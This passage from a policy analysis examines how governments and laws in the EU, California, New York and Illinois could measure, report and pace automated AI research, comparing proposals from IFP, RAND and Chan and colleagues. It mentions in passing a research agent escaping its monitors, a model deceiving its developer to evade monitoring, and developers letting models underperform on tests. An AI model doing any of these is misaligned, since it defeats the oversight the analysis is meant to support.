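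A shared test would still leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed the frontier's acceleration in 2024.

The score also can't show how much of an improvement is due to automation. OpenAI's curve shows a steep improvement in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. This is OpenAI's own judgement, which outsiders can't derive from the curve.

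### Confidentiality, cost and adoption

Many of the most informative metrics are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues give their highest sensitivity rating to the breakdown of compute by use, which reveals a company's resources and research productivity, and to AI's role in major decisions, which reveals its strategy. Companies already guard such information, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

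GovAI suggests that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. But totals give companies little protection when few of them report. If three companies report and one publishes its figure, each of the other two can work out its rival's figure by subtracting the published figure and its own from the total.

The proposed measurements vary widely in cost. Companies can calculate the capital share from accounts they already have. Comparing AI with people requires expensive skilled participants, and measuring compute efficiency may require a company to train models it will never use. Detecting subversion requires monitoring systems and computing power.

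Chan and colleagues also concede that most of their metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that a company might understate its figures to avoid regulation. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data themselves.

No developer seems to have adopted the whole set. Anthropic has come closest with the measurements it introduced in September, which cover AI's share of research, oversight of agents and the use of compute. In one week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work. According to Raj, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that the company plans to publish such figures regularly and has urged other leading developers to do the same. OpenAI's published figures measure other things, so the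 two companies' reports can't yet be combined. No government appears to have set up the confidential reporting that GovAI recommends, though some proposals would require reports on research automation.

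## What governments can already require developers to report

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on their models' risks. Some of these reports cover the use of models inside the company, where research automation takes place. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

### Which developers and risks the rules cover

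The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the company successfully contests the classification. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model.

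In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same two thresholds for Illinois' SB 315. Neither law covers a company that makes a coding tool but has never trained a model that large, no matter how much the tool speeds up other companies' research.

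California's law does not mention research automation. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a developer's model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that makes training code run faster does none of these. Research automation is relevant only if it could lead to such an incident, for example because a research agent escapes its monitors.

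New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois' definition is nearly identical.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires on internal use | Does it name research automation? | Whose risk it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies with models above 10^25 operations | A description in the report on each model | Yes | Risks from the company's model |
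| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, for internal-use reports | A summary of risk assessments every three months | No | An incident involving the developer's model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A summary of risk assessments every three months | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, for internal-use reports | A summary of risk assessments every three months | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk | As in California |
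| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, but no report to the government | Not among its main listed risks | Each company's own technology |

### Reports on models used inside a company

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. Developers don't have to state how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving. A developer could automate half its research and truthfully report that it had found little risk of a catastrophic incident.

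The European reports must contain more relevant information. A company that follows the Code must describe how its model has contributed to the development of other models. The Code defines "use" to include use by other organisations, so a company that sells a coding agent to a rival AI developer should describe that too, as far as it knows about it. The company must also outline how it will develop the model further over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models", which needn't be its own. Both the seller's and the buyer's reports could therefore reveal that one developer is buying AI help from another, although the buyer need only give a "high-level description" of its development plans.

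Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office about changes that affect systemic risk more widely, such as a new model design that makes training much more efficient. The office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It can ask for detailed records of a model's design, tests and safeguards. Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission, which includes the office, request any other information it needs to check whether a company complies. These powers are mainly useful for investigating one company at a time.

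The main weakness of the European system is timing. A report is due when a company puts a model on the EU market, so a model used only by its own staff doesn't need one. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models on the market. The American summaries cover unreleased models and arrive more often, but they may contain nothing about the pace of research.

### Whether anyone combines the reports

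From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines information from many developers. But the report covers only critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. It doesn't include the quarterly summaries, which the office must keep confidential and show only to staff with a specific need to know.

Two other Californian agencies will produce yearly reports. The Attorney General will summarise reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology will advise on whether the law's definitions still fit the most advanced models and developers. The department will therefore have to review the whole field, but only to advise on whom the law should cover. The law doesn't require anyone to measure how fast AI research is advancing, although the legislature wrote that legislation was needed to "track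 the frontier of artificial intelligence research".

The first combined report in Illinois, due in January 2029, will cover incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it must also include other relevant developments, which could include the pace of research. Large developers in Illinois must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That will make it easier for outsiders to compare companies, but won't help them measure acceleration unless the summaries mention it. New York's financial regulator, which will enforce the RAISE Act, has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether the regulator could use that power to require a common measurement of research automation.

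The EU's AI Office will probably have the best information about the whole field. Besides the model reports, it receives each company's framework, which must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Companies may base these estimates partly on joint forecasts with their competitors. But the Code's chairs warned in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow developments at the frontier, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit. The office may have more capacity now. If it estimated the field's pace, it could send the estimate to the companies, and the Code would require them to take it into account when they identify risks.

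The White House accord of 29 September doesn't commit companies to report anything to the government. Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The one-page text, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

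The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to compare how much they have automated, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027. Nothing the White House has released gives the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

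### Government testing of models

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come closer to monitoring the whole field, because they test models from several developers. In December 2025 the British institute published a report on frontier trends that drew on its tests of many models. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, such tests can show that capabilities are advancing faster, but not why. The British institute has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs pointed out, so it depends on developers to give it access before release.

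The same is true of the testing that President Trump ordered on 2 June. Newsday (2026) reports that the federal government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, but only if their developers agree. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Officials could measure how fast the frontier is advancing by repeating the same benchmarks, though the public might never see the findings. In September, a coalition asked the White House to release the framework it uses for these reviews, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

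### Five developers at 1.4 times their earlier pace

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 five large developers all speed up to 1.4 times their earlier pace. They use one another's coding tools and get half their ideas from each other. In the spillover model used earlier, each would still advance at 1.2 times its earlier pace without its own models, so those models contribute a factor of 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. None has reached Anthropic's threshold of a factor of 2 or OpenAI's threshold of a factor of 5. All five follow the EU's Code, and each releases a new model on 1 July.

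| Body | When it first gets relevant information | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Before its report, due around 1 February 2027 | Whatever the companies volunteer |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | Around 1 April 2027 | Each developer's view of its internal risks, possibly with nothing about pace |
| Federal reviewers, the UK institute and CAISI | Around June 2027, if developers cooperate | What each new model can do |
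| EU AI Office | Around 1 July 2027 | How each developer uses AI to build models, possibly including rivals' tools |
| Readers of California's public report | January 2028 | The incidents of the past year, if there were any |
| Auditors in Illinois | 2028 | Whether each developer has complied with the law |
| Readers of Illinois' public report | January 2029 | Incidents, and possibly other developments |

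The state agencies would get information early, but reading all the summaries together would not help if none of the five developers reports its pace. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois audit as a check on whether a developer has substantially met the law's requirements. A developer can meet them while its research speeds up, so the auditors could find that all five had complied.

Government testers would see only a small change at first. The frontier would also advance at 1.4 times its earlier pace, since five equal speed-ups don't add up to a larger one. If the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index normally rises by 15 points a year, it would now rise by 21. By July 2027 it would be only 3 points above the old trend, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model is more than 6 points wide. After a year the gap would be 6 points, so testers might have reasonably good evidence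 of the speed-up by early 2028.

The AI Office could find out sooner from the companies' forecasts. Suppose each company had expected to reach its next risk level in 14 months. At 1.4 times the pace, it would get there in 10. If all five shortened their estimates by about four months, the office could reasonably suspect that the whole field had sped up. But companies may give wide ranges, and they only have to review their frameworks once a year unless they have reason to think the frameworks are becoming inadequate. The revised estimates could arrive in the spring of 2027 or not until 2028.

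### Why the duties fall on individual companies

A regulator can inspect a company's records and punish it for breaking the law. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. A limit on the field's total pace would be much harder to enforce. If the law had limited the field in the example to 1.3 times its earlier pace, no single developer could have ensured compliance. Even if one had stopped using AI for research, the other four would still have advanced at about 1.35 times their earlier pace.

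Companies also need to know in advance which duties they will have. California's law requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine before training a model if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue largely meet those conditions. A duty triggered when competitors sped up would not, because it could take effect halfway through a developer's training run even if the developer had changed nothing.

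These are good reasons not to hold a company responsible for the whole field's progress, but they don't rule out measuring that progress. California will combine incident reports from many developers without holding any of them responsible for the total, and a public body could do the same with information about research automation.

The present design is also weaker than it seems. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and developers set the thresholds in the frameworks they must follow. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, has no threshold for the pace of research, so OpenAI could not violate it by advancing too quickly.

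## Proposals for governments to monitor and pace the whole field

The laws now in force don't cover what a government should do if the whole field speeds up. Three publications of 2026 address that gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP) answered the employees' letter of July with 23 recommendations to the US government. On 28 September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to prepare for years of AI progress happening within months or less. The 22 researchers behind it include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wrote on their own behalf, according to TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów*. In October, the RAND paper by Sarma and colleagues added its own policy options.

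### What governments would learn

All three proposals start with collecting information. Sarma and colleagues, who found no systematic reporting on research automation, look for policies that would work well however AI develops. Compulsory reporting would do so, because the data would be useful even if automation stalled. A permanent speed limit would hold back research for little benefit if automation turned out to add little speed.

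Chan and colleagues want companies to send standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some would help detect the start of an acceleration, such as AI's share of research contributions and how fast training becomes more efficient. Others concern oversight, including how a company decides to give AI more research work and what incidents follow. Many of the indicators overlap with GovAI's metrics, which Chan also helped write.

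The most useful addition is a breakdown of research spending into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Analysts could use it to estimate the return to research, which the paper calls r. Under full automation, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals together span about 0.4 to 3.2.

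If AI did all the research, r stayed near the middle of those estimates and nothing else slowed progress, software quality would first double in 4.5 months, and each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The timing of reports would therefore matter a lot. A company that reported every three months, as California's law provides, would complete two-thirds of a doubling before its first report and nearly four doublings before its last.

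Auditors inside a company could notice an acceleration in research sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent assessors to test AI systems before internal use, or to work inside certain companies and audit or supervise their research. They compare the second option to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power plants. Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated their own terms with evaluators, but a government could require the same measurements at every company and compare the results.

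IFP relies much more on voluntary disclosure. It wants companies to publish data on general capabilities, on AI's research skills and on how far they have automated their own work, but it opposes requiring this by law. Congress would require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave, so a company could keep its rate of acceleration secret. IFP argues that companies should publish the data because rivals already know most of the general science and the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies weigh these interests differently than IFP does.

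The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, a bill that IFP discusses, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. This test, too, would apply to one model at a time.

IFP would also give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official. CAISI could place staff inside the leading companies. If each company had sped up moderately, these staff might realise by sharing what they saw that the whole field had sped up.

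More data won't necessarily settle the argument. CSET warns that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same indicators differently. That could make an extreme acceleration hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### What would trigger a slowdown

IFP proposes an "if-then" form of pacing, but doesn't argue that research automation justifies a slowdown today. CAISI would consult companies and other experts, then publish guidelines that set thresholds for dangerous research activities. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider incentives for moving staff and computing power to safety research, to society's defences against AI, or to spreading existing capabilities.

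IFP gives some examples of thresholds, which it stresses are only illustrations:

- models improve by more than a set amount in a given time
- an AI system finds an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption
- an AI system designs and makes a biological weapon at low cost
- misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm

Only the first depends on speed. It could also be quite high, because IFP thinks a "paced" field might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to avoid a jump like the one to Claude Mythos happening every day.

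IFP applies five criteria to any policy in this area. The policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose little burden, or be useful for other reasons, in case the risks never materialise. It shouldn't systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries, and it shouldn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. If each company measures a threshold for itself, it is hard to avoid disadvantaging careful companies, because the one that measures most honestly may be the first to slow down.

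Chan and colleagues offer a broader set of options. A government could make further development conditional on good monitoring, wider consultation, or a limit on capability growth in a given period. It could also supervise data centres that run automated research, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs there. Chan and colleagues give no figure for the growth limit and don't specify whether it would apply to a company or to the field.

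If a law had limited every company to a gain of 20 ECI points a year, Anthropic would have broken it while catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic was gaining about 22 points a year, even though the record was rising by only about 15. Applying the limit to the record would have avoided that false alarm, but the limit would then not have applied to any particular company.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent objected, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion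 people fear. This objection is strongest against tests of a single skill. A threshold on the field's pace measures the feared acceleration directly, though possibly late.

### How to check compliance

A company could promise to slow down but carry on in secret. Suppose breaking a limit would earn the company $2 billion, and the penalty for getting caught was $10 billion. Cheating would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught was above 20%. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, cheating would be profitable even if inspectors caught the company every time.

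IFP thinks legal threats might be enough inside the United States, but that an agreement with China would need better technology. It describes four methods:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre meters | Devices record power use to infer what kind of work the chips are doing | An operator can disguise one kind of work as another |
| Verification on the chip | The chip produces secure evidence about the code it runs | Current chips do this only in a limited way |
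| Spot checks | An inspector reruns a small sample of the work and compares the results | The inspector must not learn secrets from the sample |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads confidential records, reports only whether the company complied, and then loses its memory of them | The company may find ways to trick it |

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would lend out hardware, offer prizes and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In one contest, teams would get small clusters of real chips and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams could win by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile look for undeclared data centres.

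These methods are particularly weak at detecting automated research. Power meters can often distinguish training a large model from running a finished one. But AI agents that do research are finished models, so their power use may look much like that of agents that serve customers. A rule against large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a rule against automated research. IFP concedes that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only for safety purposes might be impossible to verify even in principle. This poses a problem for IFP's own plan, which depends on moving resources from one purpose to another.

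### Whom the proposals would reach

| Question | IFP | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What would governments measure? | Mainly risk practices and incidents; companies would volunteer data on speed | Automation, pace, spending and oversight, through compulsory reports |
| Does the threshold apply to a company or the field? | Mostly to an AI system; one example uses the rate of improvement | Unspecified |
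| Who decides? | CAISI writes guidelines with advice from companies; political leaders coordinate the response | Governments, with help from independent auditors |
| What follows? | Incentives to move staff and compute | Conditions on development, growth limits or pauses of particular jobs |
| How would it reach foreign developers? | Talks with China, cooperation between national AI institutes, intelligence and export controls | International agreements and tools to verify them |
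| How would it reach open-weight developers? | No separate rule; better defences before their models catch up | No separate rule; supervision of data centres could cover heavy users |

Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research skill or above a fixed skill level. The fixed level would eventually cover an open-weight developer that advanced by copying others, whereas a frontier rule alone would exempt that developer for as long as it stayed behind the frontier. Neither rule would cover a company that had no capable model of its own and bought all its AI assistance.

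### Who has to slow down?

Neither IFP nor Chan and colleagues explain how to divide cuts between developers if the whole field passes a threshold set by a government. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose four developers, A to D, use 8, 4, 2 and 2 units of computing power for AI research, and the government wants to reduce the total from 16 to 12.

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | D keeps | What the rule encourages |
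|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts of 1 unit each | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Mergers |
| Cuts in proportion to research compute | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | A rush to add compute before the cut |
| The whole cut falls on the leader | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Hiding a lead |

Equal cuts are simple, but they would leave fewer and larger companies. They take an eighth of A's research compute and half of C's. If C and D merged, three companies would share the cut, and the merged company would keep 2.67 units instead of the 2 that C and D would keep between them if they stayed separate. A newcomer with one unit would raise the total to 17, so each of the five developers would have to give up one unit, leaving the newcomer with none.

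Proportional cuts preserve each company's relative position, so the leader is more likely to accept them than its critics are. They also give companies a reason to expand before the cut. If A expects a cut to 12 units in total and first grows from 8 units to 12, the total rises from 16 to 20 and everyone keeps 60% instead of 75%. A then has 7.2 units instead of 6, while B has 2.4 instead of 3. Every company has this incentive, so the field would speed up just as it approached the threshold. A government could prevent this by basing the cuts on an earlier year, though that would penalise companies that had since grown for ordinary reasons. Companies could also relabel research as customer service, which would be hard to detect with meters.

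If only the leader has to cut its research, most developers can carry on as before. Suppose that, in the spillover model used earlier, four developers advance at 2.2 times the pre-AI pace and the government wants to hold the frontier to 1.9. It could require each of the four to reduce its research output from 3 to 2.5, or only the leader to reduce its output from 3 to 2. If only the leader slowed down, its rivals would still advance at 2.1 and would close a three-month lead in about two years and nine months. Whichever rival then took the lead would have to slow down too.

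Such a rule could hold the frontier to the limit indefinitely, but more and more developers would catch up, so safeguards would have to work at more companies. The rule would also make second place attractive. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. A leader could avoid those losses by keeping its best model out of the tests or letting it do badly on them. Even with honest tests, recent models' scores are so uncertain that it may be unclear which company is ahead.

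A government could avoid naming a leader by publishing a ceiling that rises over time. For example, it could forbid any developer to use a model that scores above 175 on an agreed index for AI research before July, or one that scores above 180 before November. Every company would know the limits in advance, and only those that reached the ceiling would have to wait. But a company could save up better methods while it waited and then make a large jump on the permitted date. Proportional cuts from a past baseline are probably better for a slowdown of a few months, because they don't change any company's rank. A rising ceiling looks more practical for a limit that lasts years, because the baseline would become outdated.

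Any rule also has to be more attractive to developers than continuing to race. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI, which then does the same) when another party faces the same decision. Conitzer argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If so, two companies could reject the same rule for different reasons, one because it expects large gains from racing and the other because it thinks the danger is small.

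### Is AI-assisted research dangerous in itself?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI and was speaking for himself, thinks the debate has lost its focus. He distinguishes weak recursion, where people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, where a technology plans and builds its own successor without people. Weak recursion is ordinary. Smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened.

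Ball thinks METR's findings about Anthropic are good evidence only of weak recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. He adds that companies have greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI, so the speed-up still depends on how much they can spend. Sarma and colleagues support him on one point, as they found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that people have used AI models for years to write code for the next ones.

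Ball warns that fear of strong recursion could lead governments to treat all AI-assisted research as dangerous. They might then block new medicines and materials, along with safety research that depends on capable models. He still wants laws that keep people in real control of AI development, and he supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents.

One reply is that weak recursion can gradually become strong recursion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but they think AI may differ because it can take over a growing share of the research, so each advance speeds up more of the work leading to the next. In the same newspaper article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says companies are much closer than before to AI that makes large improvements on its own.

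Ball also accepts that weak recursion could soon produce faster progress than ever and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. A law against only strong recursion would not address that, because people could stay in charge at every company while AI assistance doubled the pace of the whole field. His argument is a good reason not to ban AI-assisted research, and it fits IFP's preference for narrow targets. It is a weaker reason to oppose measuring the field's speed or setting a limit that applies only when the speed becomes extreme.

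### Doubts about pacing itself

Fist, Khan and colleagues, whose think tank proposed conditional pacing, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. Slower progress could delay new treatments for disease, and full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. But they fear that a government without a plan would overreact to a crisis, perhaps with a broad ban on data centres.

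A conditional plan avoids slowing down too early but increases the risk of acting too late. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, favours a slowdown now and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Someone who shares that estimate would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed warning, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand would not.

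Governments could also abuse the power to slow companies down. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. This risk depends partly on the allocation rule, because officials who can decide which company is the leader have more room for favouritism than officials who apply a published formula to audited figures. IFP's plan has a weakness here, because CAISI would write the thresholds while also advising the companies and paying for some of their safety work. Ball had a more basic doubt. He wrote in February, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that the public was relying on faith in the laboratories, but that he was sceptical of policymakers' ability to design good standards.

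The last common objection is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead. If American developers slowed from 2.2 to 1.9 times the pre-AI pace and Chinese developers continued at 2.2, that lead would last nearly five years. If American developers halted completely, it would last eight months. A four-month lead would last about two and a half years under the slowdown and four months under a halt. These estimates are all optimistic, because followers can copy, and IFP thinks a well-equipped state could already steal a model's parameters, which would end the lead at once.

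IFP proposes that the United States first lengthen its lead over China. American developers have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and IFP thinks tighter export controls could raise that to more than a hundred times and add several months to the lead. By one industry estimate, ending distillation would add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead might grow to over two years. The United States would then have time to be more careful, but China might be less willing to agree to joint limits with a country that was restricting its chip supply.

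In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject the assumption that security depends on winning the race to AGI. They consider an all-out race a serious risk to the United States but don't propose restricting the pace of AI. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could withstand a period when someone else was ahead.
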